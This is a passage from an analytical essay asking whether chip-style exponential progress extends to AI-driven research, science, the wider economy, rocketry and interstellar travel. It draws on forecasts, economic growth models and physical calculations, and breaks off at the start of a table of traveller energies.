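Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which fits well, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Under the assumptions of Cotra's calculation, scarce computing also holds progress back so strongly that a tenfold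 increase in labour only doubles its pace.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in November, mainly because of the METR assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent. They now expect AI systems that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simpler methods extend recent trends and mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback from automation, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate.

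These forecasts do not independently confirm a runaway, because they take METR's estimate and its redacted evidence as inputs. Several also extend a short trend, as earlier writers did with Moore's law. As with Elo ratings, nobody knows how many points on the benchmark index correspond to a given improvement in research ability, so its growth cannot be used to determine whether p is above or below 1.

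A doubling in pace could be like Yudkowsky's single bond, a large gain that happens once. It would start a runaway only if each improvement in the models sped up research further without a matching increase in chips. There are early signs of this. Lifland and colleagues also consider an estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, and a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be rapid compounding. But two uncertain estimates are not enough to establish that trend, and adding the May figure to the group's model moves its predicted dates later.

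None of these measurements concerns the design or manufacture of chips. Companies have gained computing power in the 2020s mainly by spending more and using transistors better, and no one has yet shown that AI has shortened the doubling time of hardware. The feedback researchers are measuring in 2026 is therefore closer to the one Good described than to the speed explosion Yudkowsky derived from Moore's law.

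## From better computers to progress in everything else

The speed-up that AI companies measured in 2026 took place within computing, where a company can copy a better program to all its machines almost at once. The fourth step of the argument from Moore's law is the claim that cheap computation, or the intelligence that runs on it, will make other technologies and eventually the whole economy follow a similar curve.

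### How computing could spread its gains

Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which can take a laboratory months or years to determine. DeepMind has published more than 200 million of these predictions. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, so it made old experiments more useful. Fields without such a store of data have less to gain from this approach.

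Kurzweil relies more on the idea that other fields turn into information technologies. He expects biology to improve as computing does once biologists can read and edit genes as data. Gene sequencing seems to support this. By the US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average. But the pace varied widely, with the cost halving about every 20 months until late 2007, every eight months from then until 2015, and about every five years after that.

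Cheaper chips were not the main cause of the fall in DNA sequencing costs either. In his essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, about 2009), Kevin Kelly asked the biophysicist Rob Carlson, who tracks these costs, how much Moore's law had lowered them. Carlson credited new methods, cheaper chemicals and machines that read many pieces of DNA at once. If Moore's law stopped, he said, "I don't think it would have much effect", except perhaps on making sense of the data.

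Cheap sequencing did not make drugs cheap to develop, either. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The trend has improved somewhat since then, but much more slowly than sequencing has. Reading a genome is one step in finding a drug, and the later steps include tests in animals and patients that take years.

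The most ambitious mechanism is automated research. If AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, every field that depends on research could speed up. This is the strongest version of the claim because it doesn't require other technologies to share the properties that made chips improve so quickly.

### Why chips were a special case

Engineers could store a bit in less and less matter because a memory cell only needs two states that a circuit can tell apart, and each reduction also saved energy. But an aircraft seat has to hold a person, an engine has to deliver a certain force, and a house has to enclose a certain amount of space. Kelly collected technologies whose performance was doubling every 8 to 30 months, such as data storage and gene sequencing, and noticed that all of them involved working with very small things. He found nothing similar among things that people try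 to make bigger or faster. Moore joked that if aircraft had improved like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox.

Chip makers also print a whole layer of a chip at once, and exposing a layer takes about as long for a billion transistors as for a million. By contrast, workers have to assemble a Boeing 747 from about six million parts.

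Aircraft also need disproportionately more energy as they get faster. At a given height, air resistance rises roughly with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed takes four times the energy per kilometre and eight times the power. Ten doublings would make an aircraft about a thousand times as fast but require about a billion times the power. Flying higher, where the air is thinner, offsets part of this increase. Shrinking a transistor, by contrast, makes it faster and reduces its energy use, at least while Dennard scaling lasts.

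Energy technology is close to limits of another kind. An ordinary silicon solar cell can convert at most about 34 percent of sunlight into electricity, and a wind turbine can capture at most about 60 percent of the energy in moving air. *The "New Energy Economy"*, a report by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that opposes a rapid move to renewables, puts the best commercial solar cells of 2019 above 26 percent and the best turbines above 40 percent. Neither efficiency can double again, although stacking a second material on the silicon raises the limit for solar cells.

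### Moore's curse

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil uses the phrase "Moore's curse" for the unrealistic expectations that chips have created. In *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*, Smil (2008) recalls that promoters of nuclear power in the early 1970s expected America's coal-fired power stations to be obsolete by 2000. That year they still generated about half of the country's electricity.

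In *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Smil later calculated how fast several basic technologies had improved. The table converts his rates into doubling times and adds some technologies that improved faster. The figures for solar panels and batteries are based on price falls of nearly 90 percent during the 2010s.

| Technology | What improved | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
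| Gene sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2001–2022 | 1.2 |
| Chips | Transistors per chip | Moore's law | 2 |
| AI chips | Computation per dollar | Since the early 2010s | 2.5 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 2010–2020 | 3 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Storage per dollar | 2010–2020 | 3 |
| Intercontinental travel | Speed | 1900–1958 | 12 |
| Outdoor lighting | Light per watt | 1881–2014 | 22 |
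| New American cars | Distance per litre | 1973–2014 | 28 |
| American maize | Yield per hectare | Since 1950 | 35 |
| Steel | Output per unit of energy | 1950–2010 | 41 |
| Steam turbines | Electricity per unit of heat | 1900–2000 | 46 |

Differences in these rates compound over time. In fifty years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 33 million, while one that doubles every 35 years grows by a factor of 2.7.

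Smil's comparison is a little unfair, because most of his measures are physical efficiencies, which have ceilings, while prices can keep falling after efficiency has stopped rising. Solar panels and batteries show how much this matters. Kelly wrote in 2009 that their progress was not exponential, but their prices collapsed shortly afterwards, mainly because of mass production. Panels follow Wright's law, the observation that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For panels, that has been about 20%, so halving the price requires cumulative production to grow almost ninefold. Prices can fall this way as long as sales keep multiplying, but sales can't do so forever.

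A new physical principle can also produce very fast improvement outside electronics. Smil (2022), in *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*, gives the example of bombs. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 million tonnes in 1961, which amounts to a doubling about every 16 months. No country has tested a larger bomb since, because nobody had a use for one.

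### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Aviation is the best-documented case of a fast-improving technology whose main measure of performance stopped rising. By Smil's figures, the speed of intercontinental travel rose from 35 km/h on an ocean liner in 1900 to 885 km/h on a Boeing 707 in 1958. If it had kept rising by the same percentage each year, airliners in 2026 would cruise at about 40,000 km/h, enough to escape the Earth's gravity, and would pass the speed of light early in the twenty-third century.

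According to a passage by the writer Damien Broderick that Kelly quotes, the US Air Force plotted such a curve in 1953 using the speeds of the fastest flying machines, and found that it reached orbital speed within four years, with the Moon possible soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Kelly takes this as a sign that such curves reveal something about technology that experts miss.

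However, extending the speeds in Kelly's essay does not put orbital flight in 1957. Aircraft flew at 6.8 km/h in 1903, 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. An exponential curve through the 1903 and 1953 speeds reaches orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in 1983. Starting from 1905 instead moves the date to 2003. The Air Force must have drawn a much steeper curve to reach orbit by 1957, perhaps one that included rockets, since German V-2s had passed 5,000 km/h in 1944. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik was also a missile meant to carry nuclear warheads. The forecast came true because two governments paid for rockets, and progress slowed once their motive for doing so weakened. No crew has travelled much faster than Apollo 10's did in 1969.

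The biophysicist John Platt was among those who predicted this. He argued in the 1960s that rapid changes of this kind, including the rise in travel speed, follow S-curves and would level off.

Aircraft makers expected supersonic jets to take over passenger travel. In the talk on his website Idle Words, Cegłowski explains that Boeing gave its best engineers the 2707, a supersonic airliner that was supposed to fly at about 2,900 km/h. The company's second-choice team designed the 747 as a stopgap. They gave it a hump to make freight easier to load, because airlines planned to use it as a cargo plane once supersonic jets took over. Pan Am, the leading American airline, had more than 90,000 names on a waiting list for flights to the Moon.

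Boeing never built the 2707. Faster aircraft needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel. The Air Force flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months and found that the sonic booms bothered people. The exhaust also threatened the ozone layer. Concorde, the European supersonic airliner, carried passengers until 2003, but few people could afford it. Airliners still cruise at around 900 km/h. Cegłowski says the Boeing 787 flies slightly slower than the 707, but by Smil's figures it is a few percent faster.

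Passengers also gained less from each increase in speed. On a 6,000-kilometre flight, doubling the speed from 450 to 900 km/h saves nearly seven hours. The next doubling saves a little over three hours and the one after that less than two, while the trip to the airport takes as long as before. Military aircraft stopped getting faster too, as charts in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* show, and air forces care much less about noise and fares, so those can't be the whole explanation. Very fast aircraft also become extremely hot, and missiles and satellites replaced them for some missions.

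The case also tests the idea that cheap computation speeds up everything else. Engineers made the 747's 75,000 technical drawings by hand, while Boeing designed the 787 on computers millions of times as powerful as those of the 1960s. The gains went into fuel economy, which passengers do pay for. New airliners burned about 45 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968. That is an improvement of around 1.3 percent a year, slightly below Smil's usual range.

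### Was computing good enough in 2014?

Cegłowski used the history of aviation to forecast the future of computing. He argued that personal computers and phones had become good enough for most people, and that the industry was turning away from very high performance because few customers needed it. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the same as the internet of 2014. He also dismissed hopes for AI, saying that people who did serious work in the field found its progress "slow and linear" and that the best brain simulation was of a worm with 302 neurons.

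He was partly right about personal devices, since clock speeds have barely risen and a phone several years old still handles messages, photographs and maps well. But he was badly wrong about demand for high performance. Within a decade, buyers were spending more on AI chips each year than the computer industry had ever spent on a single kind of processor, and by 2026 more than a billion people used AI. Web pages in 2060 may still look familiar, but many people already ask a chatbot questions they would have typed into a search engine in 2014.

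The parallel between airliners and computers failed because people found a new use for computers, training neural networks, that needed far more computing power than browsing did. No such use has turned up for much faster airliners. Whether a technology is good enough depends on what it is used for, and a curve of past speeds can't show whether another use will appear. This counts against confident predictions that progress will halt, but it gives no reason to expect a new use for every technology.

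### When fast sectors wait for slow ones

Economists have asked how much a single fast-improving input can help a whole economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) stresses that production needs land, energy, materials, skilled people, permits and much else, and that an input that improves more slowly than the rest becomes a bottleneck for overall growth. Even if generating electricity became almost free, he notes, consumers would gain little at first, because most of what they pay for is delivery.

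Hanson also worked out what explosive growth would require. In his model, with typical attitudes to risk,

total growth = s(p − n) / (i − s)

Here s is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, p is the yearly rate at which they discount the future, n is population growth, and i is the share of an investment's return that goes to the investor. For 1995 he took p = 3 percent, n = 1.4 percent, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34, which gives growth of 3.4 percent a year. As s approaches i, growth rises steeply, reaching 14 percent at s = 0.45 and 78 percent at s = 0.49.

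People save that much only if there are enough good projects to invest in. At s = 0.34, the worst project anyone funds returns 10 percent a year. That return has to be 32 percent at 0.45 and 160 percent at 0.49. New technology would therefore have to improve nearly all projects, not just make some of them very profitable. Hanson doubted that any single invention could do this, but he thought all new technologies together might, in roughly a century and a half. His value for i is a guess, so the exact figures matter less than the need to improve nearly all projects.

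In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred during each. If the pattern continued, he suggested, a new period might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. He called this only a weak suggestion, which is fair, since it rests on two transitions and very rough guesses about prehistoric output. The fit does not depend on Moore's law, and it cannot show what would cause the next transition.

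### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reduces the question to how easily information can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their money on an input as it gets cheaper, because they switch to it so heavily. If σ is below 1, they spend a shrinking share on it, and further improvement eventually stops mattering.

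A small calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of the cost of production and everything else stays fixed. If producers get X times as much computing, output rises by a factor of

Y = (0.05 · X^ρ + 0.95)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

or, when σ is exactly 1, by X^0.05.

| σ | A thousand times the computing | A million times | Unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|---|
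| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | No limit |
| 1.25 | 2.0 | 16 | No limit |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2,600 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite computing raises output by only about 5 percent. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25 in which information capital, such as computers and software, improved by 10 percent a year and the number of workers stayed constant. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart, although the rate of innovation stayed constant. Wages also soared, though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

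He then looked for signs of such a takeoff in American data, mostly up to 2014. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
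| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Its share is rising | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Badly measured computing gains show up in other industries | No broad sign of this | Negative |

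In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded from an earlier draft that the data had rejected four of the six predictions. That slightly overstates the results in the 2017 version, where the result for one of the four is ambiguous.

The tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by 2014, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus estimated his dates by extending slow trends at a constant pace, but in his simulation the acceleration becomes obvious only when capital receives about 80 percent of income. The data also end before the AI boom. Computers' share of the capital stock had been falling, for example, but spending on data centres has probably reversed that.

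Nordhaus explains why older data might mislead. Labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but it becomes infinite when the aircraft needs none. Even with help from computers, people remain the bottleneck unless machines replace them completely. To replace people throughout the economy, machines would also have to do work such as building, repairing, carrying and nursing.

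He is less convincing about materials and energy. He points out that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and infers that miniaturisation can overcome physical limits on growth. This holds for computation, but steelmaking has much less room to improve. Making a tonne of liquid iron from ore takes at least about 9 gigajoules, and Smil's figure for a tonne of steel in 2010 was just under 20, so efficiency can only about double from that level.

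### What AI has done for science

By 2026 researchers could directly observe whether AI was speeding up work outside computing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 45-hour week, saving seven hours would allow at most 18 percent more work.

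The survey also found the bottlenecks that Hanson had described. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the results. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the typical scientist may gain less than the results suggest.

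Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary of it, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists hardly used AI for the tasks it was least suited to, which included most physical work.

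Anthropic's economists also modelled how much AI might increase research output. With current AI, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output in those fields would rise as much as 15- or 16-fold. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work limits the gains, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Even the largest would be a one-time increase of about four doublings, which takes eight years under Moore's law. Continued exponential growth would require physical work to speed up as well.

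Discovery may also not grow in proportion to the number of papers. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI raised the impact of individual scientists while narrowing the range of topics studied across science. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once ideas are easy to produce, choosing which ones to test becomes the hard part. An AI that chose well could avoid many wasted experiments, so better thinking can partly make up for slow laboratories.

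Robots could take over some laboratory work. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Other delays have little to do with equipment. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists ethics and safety approvals that take many months, revisions to papers that can take years, and the years it takes to train a scientist. Governments and universities could shorten some of these delays, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take that long, however quickly machines designed the drug.

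## From faster computers to travel between the stars

Slow laboratories and long trials limit what faster computers can do for science on Earth. Space travel adds the cost of launch, the energy needed to move quickly, and distances that light takes years to cross. Even so, several writers who argued that computers would soon match human minds also expected intelligence to settle the solar system and then reach other stars.

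### Who expects expansion into space

In the last of Kurzweil's six epochs, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence first makes the best use it can of the matter and energy nearby, then spreads outward as fast as physics allows. He wrote that the speed of this expansion would depend on whether anyone finds a way around the limit set by the speed of light. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec similarly imagined intelligent machines moving out from Earth, with pioneers doing physical work at the edge while those behind them turned the settled regions into ever better computers.

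Vinge had been reluctant to describe such a future, and in 1993 he called even interplanetary empires "Post-Human". But in *The Stars Are Not Too Far*, Vinge (2011) described two routes to the stars. If a singularity happens, AIs could probably travel in starships the size of a soda can, pushed by "almost-ordinary lasers", and adjust their consciousness so that the trip seemed short. If it doesn't, people might still settle the inner solar system once launches become cheap. He thought that with industry among the asteroids, the economy could be a million times larger by the end of the century, making interstellar flight affordable.

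The second route requires faster growth than it appears to. A millionfold increase between 2011 and 2100 means growth of about 17 percent a year, close to the 20 percent that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

In 2026 the idea appeared in company documents. When Elon Musk merged his rocket company SpaceX with his AI company xAI in February, he wrote that the aim was to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", and SpaceX repeated the phrase in the mission statement of its May filing to sell shares (Fortune, 2026). Unlike Kurzweil, Musk expects money to drive the expansion. Universe Today quotes him saying that data centres in orbit "will fund and enable" growing bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and eventually expansion to the universe.

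### Is there a Moore's law for rockets?

All these plans except Kurzweil's and Moravec's most distant ones depend on cheap launches. In June 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a person into space, and two advocates of private spaceflight, Rick Tumlinson and Michael Potter, asked whether Moore's law could apply to space technology and expected costs to fall dramatically.

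Turner replied in The Space Review that physics favoured electronics engineers but not rocket engineers. Gabriel Roy, who ran a US Navy research programme on new jet engines, told Turner that there were "no quantum leaps in combustion". In the article's second part, Turner found no equivalent in rocketry of the larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts that Moore had credited for progress in chips. Lighter materials help a little, while more energetic fuels make a rocket more like a bomb. Demand was weak too, partly because optical fibres had taken over work that satellites might have done. Turner saw the glut of undersea cables as a side effect of Moore's law, so progress in chips had, if anything, reduced demand for launches.

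Hoerr, in *A “Moore’s Law” for space transportation*, agreed that neither demand nor new technology would start costs falling, but thought neither was necessary. A 1967 study had already found no fundamental reason why reaching orbit with the technology of the time should cost more than a few dollars a pound. Hoerr wanted manufacturers to sell small reusable spacecraft to many different owners, who would discover uses for them, as the first buyers of aeroplanes had.

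Hoerr was right that reuse mattered more than exotic engines. But SpaceX, the company that cut costs, kept its partly reusable Falcon 9 rockets and sold launches rather than spacecraft. It became its own largest customer when it began launching thousands of Starlink communications satellites.

In a 2019 article for The Space Review, Daniel Berleant and colleagues tried to defend the idea of exponential progress by measuring how long spacecraft last. For craft sent to the Moon, planets and other bodies, lifespan doubled every seven years on average, but for NASA's missions since the early 1990s it doubled only every 17. They plotted each craft by the year it stopped working rather than its launch year, because when some craft from a launch year still operate, only the shorter lifespans from that year are known. Plotting by final year creates a different bias, because the first such craft flew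 in 1959, so none that stopped working in 1965 could have lasted more than about six years. Some of the early rise in lifespan would therefore have appeared even without better engineering.

Launch costs are better evidence, and good data on them now exist. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on 4,405 launches of more than 330 rocket configurations. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, a factor of 22.5, or one halving about every 14 years. Halving every two years over the same period would have reduced the cost by a factor of six billion, to about 0.0014 cents.

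The fall was also far from steady. Costs dropped to about $20,000 by the early 1970s, helped by the huge Saturn V rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, then rose slightly and stayed roughly level until the early 1990s. Vinge complained in 2011 that a launch cost about the same as in 1969. That fits the first two decades after 1969 well, but costs were falling again by the time he wrote. An exponential curve fitted to all the years falls by only 2.9 percent a year, which halves the cost every 24 years.

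Wright's law fits slightly better. Each doubling of the total payload launched reduced launch costs by about 21 percent, slightly more than the reduction for solar panels. Since the end of the Cold War, the reduction has been about 44 percent per doubling. But costs within a single family of rockets fell by only 6 to 8 percent per doubling. Most of the decline over the past three decades came from customers moving to cheaper rockets, which can continue only as long as someone keeps designing cheaper ones.

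In their central forecast, Terzi and Nicoli expect launch costs of $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040, halving about every four years. This is plausible. When they applied their method to data up to 2015, it underestimated how far costs would fall over the next decade. SpaceX's much larger Starship, which is meant to be fully reusable, could start at about $1,000 per kilogram. However, their figures cover the estimated cost of building and flying a rocket, not the price customers pay, and they leave out development costs. SpaceX launches about three quarters of the world's payload, so it has little need to pass its savings on to customers.

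Launch costs could fall much further within the limits of physics. A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 million joules more energy than it had on the ground. That is nine kilowatt-hours, or about a dollar's worth of electricity. Rockets waste most of their energy, but fuel is a small part of what a launch costs today. Turner was right that launches would not improve as fast as chips, but too pessimistic about how much they could still improve.

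### Data centres in orbit

Hoerr wrote that spaceflight lacked a "killer app", a use so valuable that it would create mass demand. Musk thinks AI is that use. He argues that data centres in orbit would have almost constant sunlight and would not compete with towns for electricity. If he is right, progress in chips would make rockets cheaper by creating a reason to launch far more of them.

According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, each planned satellite would use an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, and every ton of satellite would support about 70 kilowatts. SpaceX hopes to begin deploying them in late 2027. Telecompetitor reports that Musk ultimately wants a million of them, and describes a plan to launch enough each year to add 100 gigawatts of AI computing. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has licensed the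 constellation.

At the 100 kilowatts per ton in Musk's plan, 100 gigawatts a year requires launching a million tons a year. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is that the whole world will be able to launch 9,100 tons a year by 2030, which they equate to 80 Starship flights. A million tons would take about 8,800 flights, or one every hour, which is a rate Musk envisages.

The table shows what launching the satellites would cost, using the 70 kilowatts per ton on SpaceX's page.

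| Launch cost per kilogram | Cost to launch one kilowatt of computing | Cost to launch a million tons |
|---|---|---|
| $3,868 (2025 average) | $55,000 | $3.9 trillion |
| $1,600 (forecast for 2030) | $23,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| $300 (forecast for 2040) | $4,300 | $300 billion |

Ho and colleagues' figures put the cost of electricity for an H100 chip over five years at about $4,300 per kilowatt. The savings from free sunlight would therefore cover the launch only if launch costs fall to about $300 per kilogram, and that excludes the price of the satellite. Musk's better argument is about speed, since a company that can't get a grid connection for years may pay a lot to avoid the wait. According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), SpaceX warned investors in its filing that its plans for orbital AI and for industry on the Moon and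 beyond "may not achieve commercial viability", which is a reasonable warning as well as a legally required one.

Musk calls a million satellites a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole output of its star. The satellites would use less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

A successful business in orbit would not necessarily lead to settlements either. The Starmind page describes computing for customers on Earth, and the satellites need no crew. Cheaper rockets would make a Mars base more affordable, but someone would still have to be willing to pay for it.

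### Why ordinary rockets cannot reach the stars quickly

Cheap launches solve only the first part of an interstellar journey. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away. In his 2007 essay *The High Frontier, Redux*, Stross scales the distance between the Earth and the Sun down to one centimetre. On that scale, Neptune is 30 centimetres from the Sun and Proxima is 2.7 kilometres away (Stross mistakenly gives 2.3). Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune.

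The costs of interstellar travel come from reaching a high speed, slowing down again, and keeping the ship working in between, so they do not rise in proportion to distance. *The arithmetic of interstellar travel*, by the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2013), assumed that they do. It took the cost of sending twelve astronauts to the Moon, scaled it up to 10,000 colonists, and multiplied it by the distance to planets 1,200 light years away. The result was about what the world economy would produce, at its present rate, over the age of the universe. Readers pointed out that a spacecraft coasts through empty space without using fuel. One added that, by the same method, the Pioneer probes of the 1970s would become more expensive every year.

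A rocket gains speed by throwing material backwards. Suppose it has mass m and throws out a small amount of fuel at speed u. Momentum is conserved, so the rocket's speed v rises by an amount dv as its mass changes by dm:

m · dv = −u · dm

Adding up these small steps from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives the rocket equation:

v = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

The logarithm makes high speeds difficult to reach. Each additional u of speed requires a starting mass 2.7 times as large, because the rocket must first accelerate the fuel it will burn later. Exponential growth in computing produced more and more performance, whereas a rocket needs exponentially more fuel to raise its speed in equal steps.

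The table shows the ratio of starting mass to final mass that a rocket needs to reach a tenth of the speed of light, about 30,000 kilometres per second. To stop at its destination as well, the rocket needs the square of that ratio.

| Engine | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio to reach a tenth of light speed | Mass ratio to reach it and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.5 | 10²⁸⁹⁵ | 10⁵⁷⁹¹ |
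| Ion engine | 50 | 10²⁶¹ | 10⁵²¹ |
| Fusion rocket (design only) | 10,000 | 20 | 400 |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no improvement in how chemical rockets are built could be enough. A fusion rocket could do it in theory, but nobody has built a fusion engine. In the 1970s a group of British engineers and scientists designed a fusion rocket, Daedalus, that would have carried 50,000 tonnes of fuel and flown past another star at 12 percent of the speed of light.

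A spacecraft can avoid the rocket equation if something else pushes it, but it still needs kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. For one kilogram at a tenth of light speed, this comes to

½ × 1 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

or 125 gigawatt-hours. China's Three Gorges Dam, the most powerful power station in the world, would need five and a half hours at full output to produce it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $12.5 million, even if none of it went to waste. Better computers could help engineers to waste less or to make the electricity more cheaply, but they can't reduce the minimum. It is also about 14 million times the energy needed to put the same kilogram into low orbit. A rocket industry that made launches almost free would have solved a much easier problem.

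### Stross's capsule and Becker's limit to growth

Stross, a science fiction writer, applied this calculation to the smallest crewed mission he could imagine. One astronaut travels to Proxima in a 2,000-kilogram capsule with self-repairing robots and everything they need to rebuild a civilisation. The trip takes 42 years at a tenth of light speed. Speeding up and slowing down take about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, equal to 400 megatons of explosive or about five days of the world's electricity. Stross assumed perfect efficiency and a power source outside the ship, which he compared to waving a magic wand.

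Going more slowly doesn't necessarily save energy if it means taking more people. Stross also considered a "generation ship" with 200 people and ten tonnes of structure for each, which would take 420 years at 1 percent of light speed. By the same formula, it would need ten times as much energy as the capsule.

He was almost as doubtful about Mars. People could live in the Gobi Desert far more cheaply, he argued, but few want to. When companies need oil from the North Atlantic, they send crews who work a shift and go home. He expected industry in space to work the same way, with robots doing most of the labour.

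The energy in Stross's example is large but not absurd. A world that produced ten times as much electricity as ours does could supply it in half a day, and people might use that much energy for something they wanted enough. His stronger point is that the mission also needs life support that runs for decades without failing, robots that can start an industrial economy from raw materials, and a way to send power across light years. Faster chips might help with the robots, but they do little for the rest unless machines become much better engineers than people.

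In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker argues against a different belief, that moving into space would let growth continue forever. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has argued that energy use can't keep growing on Earth for more than a few centuries, so industry should move into space. Becker replies that this only postpones the problem. If energy use keeps rising at its historical rate, people will need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

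The physicist Tom Murphy published the same figure in 2011, and it is easy to check. Growth of 2.3 percent a year multiplies energy use by ten every century. His calculation starts with people using about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 3 × 10¹³ times as much, or thirteen and a half factors of ten.

Other stars would not extend the growth for long. After another 1,100 years, demand would equal the output of 100 billion Suns, and the Milky Way has roughly that many stars. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of them in time. Even if people spread at the speed of light and every star were as bright as the Sun, demand would exceed supply about 700 years after it reached the Sun's full output.

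This argument rules out endless exponential growth, but not travel to the stars, which requires enough energy rather than an ever-growing amount. The Sun gives off the energy needed for Stross's mission in five billionths of a second. A civilisation that captured a tiny share of the Sun's output and then stopped growing could send out ships for as long as it liked.

Becker also rejects the idea of Mars as a refuge. He points out that even after the asteroid impact that killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, Earth was more habitable than Mars is now. Stross gives a related reply to people who want a second home for humanity in case of disaster. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007), he says it makes more sense to deflect an approaching comet than to save a few people in a lifeboat. That is true of comets, but it doesn't address dangers that nobody could deflect.

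### Sending something smaller

The best way to lower these energy figures is to reduce the mass. The table gives the kinetic energy of several travellers, excluding the energy needed to stop.

| Traveller | Mass | Share of light speed | Energy (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stross's generation ship | 2,000 tonnes | 1% | 2,500,000 |
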